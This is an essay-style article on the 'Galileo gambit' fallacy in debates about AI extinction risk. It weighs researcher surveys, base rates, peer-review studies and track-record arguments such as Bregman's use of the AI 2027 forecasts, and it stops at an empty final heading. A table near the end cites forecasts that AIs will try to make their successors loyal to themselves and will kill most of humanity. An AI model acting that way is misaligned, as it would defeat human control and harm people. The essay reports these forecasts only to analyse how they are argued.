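# The Galileo gambit in AI risk debates: "they laughed at Galileo too"

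## What the Galileo gambit is and who counts as a contrarian about AI

The Galileo gambit is an informal fallacy in which someone treats the ridicule or persecution of a view as a reason to believe it. It is named after the astronomer Galileo Galilei (1564–1642), whom the Roman Inquisition tried for defending the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. Promoters of rejected medical and scientific claims often use it. It also appears in debates about whether advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity, where people on both sides have faced mockery.

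Suppose that Maya tells her colleagues over lunch that AI will probably wipe out humanity within twenty years. Tom laughs and asks whether the office printer is in on it. Maya shrugs and says that they laughed at Galileo too. Written out in full, her argument is this:

1. People laughed at Galileo's view.
2. Galileo's view turned out to be right.
3. People laugh at Maya's view.
4. Therefore Maya's view is right, or at least deserves more belief than it would otherwise get.

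The argument doesn't depend on AI or on Maya's view of it. If Tom called the danger a fantasy at a party of AI safety researchers and they laughed at him, he could use the same four lines with only the name changed.

The weaker conclusion ("or at least deserves more belief") is also part of the fallacy. Logically Fallacious, an online catalogue of bad arguments, includes it in the definition in its entry *Galileo Fallacy*, and adds that any similar story, such as the mockery of the Wright brothers, can replace Galileo's. The entry exempts people who tell such stories only to encourage someone to try something difficult, since they aren't arguing that a claim is true.

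### Why the argument fails

Logicians call this pattern an association fallacy. Galileo was scorned, and he was right. The fallacy is to infer from his case that Maya, who is also scorned, must be right too. That inference would be valid only if everyone who is scorned were right, and nobody believes that when it is stated outright.

A single counterexample shows the gap. *The Galileo Gambit* (Richard, 2026) uses Didier Raoult, a much-cited French infectious-disease researcher who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19. Raoult's defenders cast him as a maverick whom the establishment and the drug companies wanted to silence. Critics did scorn him, but the treatment did not work, journals retracted more than twenty of his studies, and he received a two-year ban from practising medicine. If Raoult's name replaces Maya's in the argument, every premise is still true, but the conclusion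 is false.

The weaker conclusion needs a different kind of answer because it is about how often scorned views turn out to be true, and we can't determine that from the argument's logical form. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Tom's joke about the printer proves nothing either. If he thinks it does, he is making the opposite error, the appeal to ridicule, which means treating a view as refuted because people laugh at it or because it sounds absurd.

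The best-known reply to the gambit is the astronomer Carl Sagan's, in *Broca's Brain* (1979). In the passage, which Richard quotes, Sagan grants that people laughed at some geniuses but denies that everyone who gets laughed at is a genius. He says that people laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Sagan does not list Galileo, and Columbus is an awkward example. Educated people of the time already knew that the Earth was round. They disagreed with Columbus about its size, and they were right.

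Robert Park, a physicist who wrote a good deal about pseudoscience, answered the gambit by saying that to deserve comparison with Galileo, a person must be right as well as persecuted by an unkind establishment.

The fallacy's name seems fairly recent. David Gorski, a surgeon who blogs about medical quackery, used "The Galileo Gambit" as the title of a post in March 2005. Other names include "Galileo argument", "Galileo defense" and "Galileo wannabe". David Kyle Johnson's chapter on the gambit in *Bad Arguments*, a 2018 handbook of fallacies, is an academic source for it, though Logically Fallacious reports finding none. Johnson lists creationists, Bigfoot believers, UFO enthusiasts and people who deny climate change among those who rely on it. The chapter's abstract attributes the fallacy to theories that contradict the scientific mainstream, which is too broad if taken literally, because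 a person can contradict the mainstream and offer good evidence. The fallacy lies in offering the mainstream's rejection of a view as evidence for that view. This distinction matters for AI, where the mainstream view is often unclear.

Johnson also suggests that the gambit may be best described as a faulty analogy. On that reading it matters what actually happened to Galileo.

### What happened to Galileo

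In 1610 Galileo published observations made with a telescope much stronger than earlier ones, including four moons circling Jupiter. Soon afterwards he saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which meant it circles the Sun. In February 1616 a panel of theologians advising the Inquisition called the idea of a stationary Sun "foolish and absurd in philosophy" and formally heretical, and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine ordered Galileo to abandon it. Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, published in 1632, argued for the idea at length. The Inquisition tried him the next year, found him "vehemently suspect of heresy", made him renounce his opinions and banned the book. It sentenced him to prison and a day later changed this to house arrest, which lasted until he died.

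"They laughed at Galileo" is a poor summary of this. The theologians' word "absurd" comes closest to laughter, but the court's power to imprison him mattered more. Maya, by contrast, faced a joke about a printer. Galileo also did much of the mocking himself. The *Dialogue* gives the case for a stationary Earth to a plodding character called Simplicio, a name that suggests "simpleton" in Italian. In a 1610 letter to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, Galileo proposed that they laugh together at the stupidity of the crowd.

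Galileo also had evidence that others could check with a telescope, and by 1611 the Jesuit astronomers in Rome had repeated his observations. Even so, the question of whether the Earth moves was not settled in his lifetime. A rival scheme by Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, fitted the same observations, and Galileo's favourite argument for a moving Earth, based on the tides, was wrong. Direct evidence of the Earth's motion came in the following century, when James Bradley detected a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars. Richard draws the general lesson from medicine, where trials showing that antibiotics cure stomach ulcers vindicated Barry Marshall, who had blamed a bacterium for them, and his colleagues' earlier scorn added no support to his claim.

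The comparison fits AI even less closely. Whether AI will destroy humanity is a question about the future, so neither Maya nor Tom can show the other the outcome through an instrument.

### Who is a contrarian about AI?

Someone who uses the gambit claims to stand alone against a hostile majority. Checking whether that majority exists in the AI dispute requires some definitions.

An *AI-doom argument* is an argument that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. An *AI-risk sceptic* thinks that danger is very small, or too speculative to guide policy. A *capability sceptic* doubts that current AI methods will reach human-level ability. People often confuse the two kinds of sceptic, but a capability sceptic may worry a great deal about harm from AI. One researcher surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) wrote, "I am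 not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but was troubled by how people would use much stupider systems.

A *contrarian* is someone who holds a view that most of a stated group rejects. The group has to be named each time, because who counts as a contrarian depends on it.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2024 and posted in September 2026. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues, and most were academics with no tie to an AI company, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

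In the 2023 edition of the same survey, which had 2,778 respondents, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. On the plainest version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites both figures for comparison with its own. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers, though with a mean of 16.2%, at most 18% of respondents can have answered 90% or more.

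Researchers who were frightened of AI may have been more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that the team paid people to answer, and that about 15% of those contacted did so. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, which makes it hard to attribute the result to people who were already worried. Grace does not claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts, but they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is concerned, and that is what matters for deciding who is a contrarian.

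O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction because they think it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Their own survey, with 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024, asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. The most common worry was malicious use, at about 11%. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

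The two results are mostly compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Grace's survey has the stronger method. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. Their finding does correct a careless reading of Grace's, since very few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction even though most take it seriously as a possibility.

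A researcher who puts the risk at 10% is not a contrarian among researchers, but one who puts it at 90% is. So is one who puts it at one in a thousand, since at least half of the 2023 respondents gave 5% or more. Many researchers would agree with an AI-risk sceptic who says "probably under 10%". Capability sceptics had even more support, at least until recently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That survey predates the advances of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. Opinion about the danger seems to be shifting as well. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of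 the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Who counts as a contrarian depends on the group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. They had chosen to attend, so their answers don't represent any wider population. Still, an estimate of 50% was ordinary among them, though it would be extreme at a machine learning conference.

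Many Americans also take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, so a person who warns of it is wrong to claim that "everyone" is laughing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of the people polled saw at least a moderate risk. Express News' *63% of Americans fear AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) gives the figure as 63%, from a survey of 2,064 adults that Politico released.

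Some people do laugh at warnings about AI. There were several stark ones in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance above 10%. In November, the blogger Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) described a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. When Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more impressive. Alexander describes other commentators who treat the warnings as a plot to raise share prices or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors.

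Wennerberg concludes that very few people outside a small community take the doomsayers seriously. This is hard to reconcile with the polls, unless taking a risk seriously means more than telling a pollster that it exists. The audience at one book talk is weak evidence about the public, though it is decent evidence that tech-critical people in a particular milieu find talk of extinction funny.

Sceptics are mocked by different people, often those who build AI or fear it. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly wished for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Alexander is milder, but pointedly remarks that the one unworried member of the trio often called the godfathers of AI runs a $3 billion AI company. Maya and Tom can therefore both truthfully say that people laugh at them, but neither has learned much about who laughs at the other. Maya may be mocked by tech critics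 who have never read a safety paper, and Tom by engineers whose careers depend on his being wrong.

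## How to judge an appeal to ridicule

Since both Maya and Tom can truthfully say that people laugh at them, it helps to have a way of judging what follows from it. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What does the speaker conclude from the ridicule?
2. Who is laughing, and do they know the subject?
3. Would a false claim have drawn as much laughter?
4. What remains of the argument without the ridicule?

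### What does the speaker conclude?

If Maya means "so I am right", or even "so I am more likely to be right", she is using the gambit. But she may only mean "so your laughter proves nothing", which is a good reply to Tom's joke about the printer.

She could also mean "so don't be certain". That is sound but adds little, because few people claim to be certain. The blogger Scott Alexander points out that one contrary case needn't make someone less confident. A person who doubts that their lottery ticket will win can stay just as doubtful after hearing that somebody else won.

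### Who is laughing?

Laughter is some evidence against a claim if the people laughing have studied the claim, though their reasons would be better evidence. It is very weak evidence if they have never looked into the claim.

People also laugh because those around them do. In *Best Case Contrarians*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses groups in which many members know they are trapped in conformity and are waiting for a chance to escape. He argues that members who stop conforming may judge the truth no worse than everyone else.

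It can be hard to tell who knows the subject. People who find AI-doom arguments unconvincing usually stop reading about them, so the people who have studied them longest are mostly the ones they convinced. If Maya counts only critics who have read everything, she will find hardly any. Hanson lists this move in *Contrarian Excuses*, next to "They Laughed At Galileo Too", and remarks that "valid critic" can usually be defined so that supporters are in the majority. Tom can skew the count the other way by excluding anyone who works on AI safety.

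The question also applies to the person being laughed at. In five studies from 2022, Light, Fernbach, Geana and Sloman compared what people knew about science with what they thought they knew. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccines tended to know the least and think they knew the most. *Confidently Wrong* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the worry that this is circular, since disagreeing with the consensus can't by itself count as ignorance. It isn't circular if the knowledge test covers only facts that neither side disputes, and Light and colleagues used general science questions.

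*Due deference to denialism* disagrees with them about knowledge, reporting that political allegiance predicts which side people take in these disputes but that neither knowledge nor rationality does. Much of its evidence concerns climate change, on which opinion follows party lines unusually closely. Neither this finding nor theirs transfers easily to AI, because both are about ordinary people who reject a strong consensus. AI researchers have no such consensus about extinction, and those who warn of it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers.

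### Would a false claim have drawn as much laughter?

Ridicule is evidence about a claim only if true and false claims attract different amounts of it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 counts in favour of the claim, and one below 1 counts against it.

In an example with invented numbers, people make 1,000 radical claims, and 10 of them are true. The *base rate*, the share of all such claims that are true, is 1%. Critics ridicule 60% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones.

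| | Ridiculed | Not ridiculed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| False | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 897 | 103 | 1,000 |

Of the 897 ridiculed claims, 6 (0.7%) are true. Someone who learns that critics ridicule a claim should believe it slightly less, because the likelihood ratio is 60 to 90, or two thirds.

The 60% may be too low, since truth may provoke people. But even if critics ridicule every true claim, only 10 of 901 ridiculed claims are true, which raises the figure to just 1.1%. Ridicule alone would lift a claim from 1% to an even chance only if critics laughed at all 10 true claims and just 10 of the 990 false ones, and people ridicule false claims, such as those for perpetual-motion machines, far more often than that.

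Nobody seems to have made this count for real radical claims. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Kyle Siler and two colleagues, who followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the three journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

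The top 14 papers had all been rejected, but so had 92% of the papers that eventually appeared. If the journals had chosen at random, about 13 of the top 14 would still have been rejects, and there would have been about a one in three chance that all 14 were. The case closely resembles the generous version of the invented example. Of all the published papers, 1.7% reached the top 14, compared with 1.8% of the rejects. The editors seem to have had no particular skill at spotting the very best papers, but rejection was hardly a sign that a paper was one of them. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) gives a possible reason: selection methods that raise the average quality of published papers may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional ones.

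A much larger study found that rejection was clearly a bad sign. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the history of 10,580 manuscripts, drawing on papers from 146 ecology journals. They called a paper "high-impact" if its citations put it in the top tenth for its journal that year. High-impact papers were only 23% as likely as the others to have been rejected before review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. These likelihood ratios, 0.23 and 0.41, are lower than the two thirds in the invented example.

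Paine and Fox also report that mistakes were rare. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers went on to gain more citations than the median paper in the journal that had turned them down. They also found that 9.2% of rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that finally took them, which is unremarkable because one would expect about 10% of any papers to do that. The survey missed work that never found a publisher, and both authors edit journals that they were assessing.

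Smaller studies agree with the main result. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* traced 485 rejected manuscripts that had appeared elsewhere. Of these, 13 gained more than five citations in a year, compared with 80 of the 110 papers the journal had published. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by a social-simulation journal and published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own papers.

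All of these studies count citations, which measure influence more than truth, and they examine rejection rather than ridicule. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collected scientists' own accounts of how colleagues received work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Hans Krebs and Arne Tiselius, for example, had papers rejected but were not mocked. In 1937 *Nature* declined Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and another journal rejected a paper by Tiselius as too "physical" for biochemists.

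Campanario found 19 laureates who had met with scepticism or neglect from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees. A few accounts come close to the Galileo story. Sheldon Glashow recalled that people thought he and a colleague were mad for proposing to unify the forces between particles. But several others describe indifference. Allan Cormack, whose work led to the CT scanner, got almost no response to it.

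Campanario's cases can't supply a base rate, because they all come from people who turned out to be right. They show that scientists have resisted some excellent work, but not what share of the work they resisted was excellent. Campanario warns that the sample isn't even representative of Nobel laureates. The best-known stories are selected in the same way. People retell the stories of Galileo and of Barry Marshall's ulcer bacteria because both men were right, and they seldom hear about scientists whose ridiculed theories were wrong.

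### What remains without the ridicule?

If Maya drops the laughter from her remark about Galileo, she has no argument left. Marshall would still have had the trials.

Hanson thinks that contrarian views are less accurate than standard ones on average, and that honest contrarians should admit it. If they want outsiders to make an exception for them, they should point to a sign of being right that outsiders can check. A record of successful predictions could be one. A *track-record argument* holds that a mocked group deserves belief because its past predictions came true. It differs from the Galileo gambit because it doesn't rely on the mockery as evidence.

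In the invented example, the odds that a ridiculed claim was true were 6 to 891. Suppose that supporters of one such claim used it to make five independent predictions, each twice as likely to come true if the claim was true than if it was false, and all five came true. Each success doubles the odds, so five successes multiply them by 32. The odds are now 192 to 891, a probability of about 18%. The claim is still probably false, but it is over 25 times as likely to be true as before and may well deserve an investigation.

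This calculation overstates the probability if the predictions are not independent or if the supporters reported only their successes. If all five predictions followed from a single guess that computers would keep getting faster, they count as one prediction, and the probability is only 1.3%. To see the effect of unreported failures, suppose that each prediction had an 80% chance of coming true if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false. A failed prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 60, or one third. Three unreported failures would divide the odds by 27, and the probability would fall back to 0.8%.

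A prediction that both sides would have made has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either side. Maya may have predicted that AI would learn to write good software. If Tom predicted it too but thinks it's harmless, her correct prediction doesn't favour her view over his.

Supporters can also argue that their case is strong and the replies are weak. A user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people fear an AI catastrophe, was worried about AI largely because the counter-arguments seemed bad, and asked how far to trust this reasoning. The user wanted to know whether other arguments had seemed ridiculous to most people, yet been solid and poorly answered, and whether those arguments had turned out to be true. The user asked people to hide the outcomes so that readers could guess first.

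One person replied with eight ideas that once sounded ridiculous but proved true, such as germ theory and plate tectonics, and eight that proved false, such as phlogiston and cold fusion. We can't infer from the even split how often ridiculous-sounding ideas prove true, because the writer chose how many of each to list. Phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, hardly belongs on the list, because it was a respectable theory in its day.

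Other replies were more useful. One person cited Thomas Malthus's argument that population must outgrow the food supply. Before birth rates began to fall, the usual answer amounted to "somehow it will be fine", and so far it has been. Another cited the philosopher Bertrand Russell's Cold War argument that humanity faced extinction, barbarism or a world government. It sounded cogent, but none of the three has happened. A third mentioned the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which hardly anyone outside the bomb project could have judged. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* notes that before the first test, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost certainly impossible.

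These answers can't show how often such arguments prove true, because people supplied whatever cases they happened to remember. But Malthus and Russell show that an argument can be hard to answer and still be wrong. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander explains that if false arguments on a subject sound as convincing to an amateur as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds gives that person no evidence that it is true. An amateur can get around this by checking some of the steps or finding someone who can.

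### "Past doomsayers were wrong"

Tom can make the opposite error without telling any jokes, by arguing that people have always predicted disaster and always been wrong, so Maya must be wrong too. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) begins with this record. In 1963 Russell told *Playboy* that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

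Alexander has analysed a cruder version that relied on a single example: people once feared coffee, and coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander parodies this reasoning by arguing that someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, so AI is a fish.

Alexander then noticed that people on the worried side argue in the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this persuasive, so he tried to work out what a single example can prove. It can refute someone who claims absolute certainty, but few people do. The speaker may intend it as a reminder of many similar cases, but then someone needs to show that false alarms are more common than warnings that people wrongly ignored, such as those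 about tobacco and leaded petrol. An example chosen at random would at least be a small sample, but a speaker who goes looking for a false alarm, or for a wrongly dismissed thinker like Galileo, is bound to find one.

Tom's argument is strongest when it rests on the whole record of extinction predictions. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on how to answer the argument, accepts it as a legitimate but weak induction. Everyone who predicted that humanity would be extinct by now was wrong, and many of them were clever and sincere. An outsider who knows nothing else about a new prediction of extinction should therefore give it a low probability. Maya can't object to this in principle, because the same reasoning gives radical claims a low base rate, so she can only offer evidence about AI in particular.

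Some people push the induction too far. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that since the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the risk should start from zero. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to learn about a danger, because an estimate of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. The record would also contain no correct predictions of extinction however great the past danger had been, since nobody would have survived to record one. This weakens the induction but doesn't destroy it, because some failed predictions, such as Ehrlich's predictions of famine, were of disasters that would have left plenty of survivors to confirm them.

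The result also depends on which predictions one counts. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* puts AI doom in the same class as Christian prophecies of the end of the world, but leaves out climate change. *Memetic Judo #1* counts only warnings that many experts supported and lists four: overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. It classes the first as false and the other three as real dangers that people have at least partly averted. That list came from memory, and counting nuclear war as averted is generous, since it might never have happened anyway. One online commenter counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species arose and wiped out its predecessor, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

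*Memetic Judo #1* gives a better objection, which it credits to the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy. The most destructive technology available has grown steadily more powerful, from clubs to nuclear weapons. For most of history, nobody could have destroyed humanity even if they had tried, so the failed prophecies of those centuries are a poor guide to a time when somebody might be able to do it.

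*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies a similar induction to one step of the AI-doom argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine cleverer than any human would design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". The paper's objection is that sixty years had passed without empirical support for this. But Good's claim was about what would happen once such a machine existed, and none existed in those sixty years. Their passing is evidence against early predictions of the machine's arrival, including Good's, but hardly any evidence against his claim about what it would do.

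Poor forecasting is a problem for Tom too. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard describes a 1937 report for President Roosevelt on future technology. The report missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the scientific groundwork for nearly all its omissions already existed. Howard uses the example to argue against alarm about AI. But the experts failed to foresee large changes, so the example should also trouble anyone who is sure that nothing drastic will happen.

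Even a reliable rule of thumb can make an expert's opinion worthless as evidence. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, describes experts who are supposed to spot rare exceptions but always give the usual answer. *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, retells the story of a security guard in a building that burglars ignore. Every noise turns out to be the wind, so the guard stops checking. The guard is right almost every night, but would also blame the wind on the night of a burglary. Ten guards with the same habit would be no more informative than one. If AI researchers laugh at Maya only because they follow the rule that doomsayers are always wrong, Tom shouldn't count their laughter as further evidence, since he already knows the rule, but he could count it if they had read her argument first.

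## When people who warn of AI catastrophe cite the mockery

Critics seldom seem to use the term "Galileo gambit" against people who warn about AI. They usually make the same charge by pointing out that many ignored warnings were false. One example is the Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The reviewer replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never happened, and that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

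The reviewer's reply is fair, although the Y2K computer bug is a poor example of a false alarm because programmers spent years fixing it. Leaded petrol shows that people can ignore a real danger, but it doesn't make this warning more likely to be true. The reviewer also avoids the opposite error by granting that a "serial doom-monger" may still be right.

### The alarm bell

A purer case comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers post. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) complained that the safety community won't accept that AI will inevitably wipe out humanity. Readers voted the post down to a score of −5.

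According to the post, researchers can say that the problem is hard or that humanity might not survive, but anyone who says it is too late becomes "a defeatist, a crank, a demotivator". The post attributes this partly to careers and grants that depend on the problem having a solution, and partly to academics accepting only what they can measure or prove, which nobody can do for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

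The comparison with quantum physics supports the second explanation. The author calls it a "precedent for this kind of blindness" because physicists resisted quantum mechanics for violating their intuitions until the evidence forced them to accept it. Even Einstein refused to accept it. The author uses neural networks in the same way. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out the limits of simple neural networks, and the field neglected the approach until deep learning vindicated it in the 2010s.

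The author says only that the researchers who reject the claim are blind, not that their rejection proves it. But if extinction isn't inevitable, the researchers are right, and there is no blindness to explain. The comparison therefore assumes the conclusion it seems to support.

One commenter called the quantum physics analogy weak. Academics developed quantum physics, the commenter wrote, and other academics accepted it after rigorous testing, which was needed because many other theories in fundamental physics turned out to be false. Einstein accepted the findings and disputed only their interpretation. The commenter had also looked at the arguments for doom at length, found them poor, and thought people rejected the author's ideas for that reason.

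The commenter is right about the history. Einstein even won his Nobel Prize for work that helped found quantum theory. Neural networks are a better example, because researchers did neglect a good idea for a long time, but the networks also won acceptance through results that anyone could check. The image-recognition system that set off their revival in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, so their history doesn't show that academics can't recognise a neglected idea.

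The term "Galileo gambit" mostly fits the post. The post's point about careers has some force. If safety researchers would reject "it's too late" whether or not it was true, an outsider can ignore their rejection, but that isn't a reason to believe the claim. For the argument itself, the author refers readers to an earlier essay about capitalism and extinction.

Some people in the field can also say such things. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem. The announcement was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky remained one of the best-known people in AI safety.

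Strangers have abused the author online, and the author deserves credit for not treating this as evidence. The post does, however, rely on a story from university, in which a star philosophy student called it absurd to deny free will but couldn't refute the author's case. The author thinks people recoil from the extinction argument in the same way, because they dislike its conclusion. But most philosophers who have studied free will disagree with the author about it, and they have had more time than the student did to prepare their arguments.

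### Bregman's two groups

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asks readers to imagine one group of experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for over a decade, and another who say things that sound insane and have been right. Bregman used to side with the first group. He laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", and he thought young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent.

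Bregman's argument is a track-record argument, not a Galileo gambit. It rests on the second group's predictions, so it would be just as strong without any mention of insanity or laughter. Its strength depends on what those predictions were about. Most of them come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 and later led the work on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

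| Prediction that Bregman cites | Outcome so far | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will continue exponentially | It did | Capability |
| By 2026, AI agents will browse the web and do tasks on their own | They do | Capability |
| By 2026, hundreds of millions of people will regularly talk to chatbots | They do | Use |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research | The speed-up has begun | Capability |
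| In autumn 2027, AIs will try to make their successor loyal to themselves | Not yet due | Misalignment |
| In 2030, AI will kill most of humanity | Not yet due | Catastrophe |

For the fourth row, Bregman relies on METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Bregman attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI itself.

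Every prediction that has come true concerns what AI can do or how many people use it. Such successes can support a prediction of catastrophe only up to a point. Suppose Tom gives a 40% chance that AI will soon surpass humans at nearly everything, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes the chance of catastrophe by this route 4%. Because earlier predictions came true, he raises the first figure to 80%, and his estimate doubles to 8%. However many capability forecasts come true, the estimate can't go above 10% unless something also changes his mind about the second figure.

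A good record might change that figure a little if it shows that the forecasters have good judgement in general. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts of 2021 held up while his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted, for example, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5×10²⁵ calculations. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on politics, such as whether governments stop a dangerous project in time. However, Nardo also credits these forecasters with predicting misalignment by reasoning about concepts, which is closer to the question of danger.

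Bregman's choice of sceptic makes the contrast look larger than it is. He picks Ed Zitron, a writer who declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. But Zitron doubts AI's capabilities, so his errors don't count against people who expected AI to become powerful and remain harmless. Bregman also compares one of the worst forecasters on one side with one of the best on the other.

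Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made a broader comparison of forecasts with actual progress over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who excel at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, as did Todd, whom many had accused of believing the hype. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This supports Bregman's claim that sceptics got capability wrong. It also shows that people can forecast capability well and still think AI is safe enough to build and sell.

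Bregman writes that the world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a figure he takes from the scenario's publishers. For most of the time since April 2025, the world was not ahead. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Progress may have overtaken the scenario since then, but "right again and again" is too generous to a forecast that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, had recently found to be too fast.

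They are also grading their own work, so the opinion of former critics is useful. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the scenario's models, concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later than it predicted, and thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. FutureSearch also reports that three of the scenario's authors moved towards FutureSearch's more cautious position during 2025, and that two of them moved back in early 2026. Because their forecasts changed, a reader judging their accuracy has to decide which ones to count.

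The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, objects to the habit of treating fulfilled predictions as a sign of special powers. He points to a reading list he compiled in 2019, whose writers criticised the AI industry's myths and its concentration of power, and says their critiques are still valid. If so, more than one group has a good record, and the two records don't conflict because the groups mostly predicted different things.

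### A year after the book

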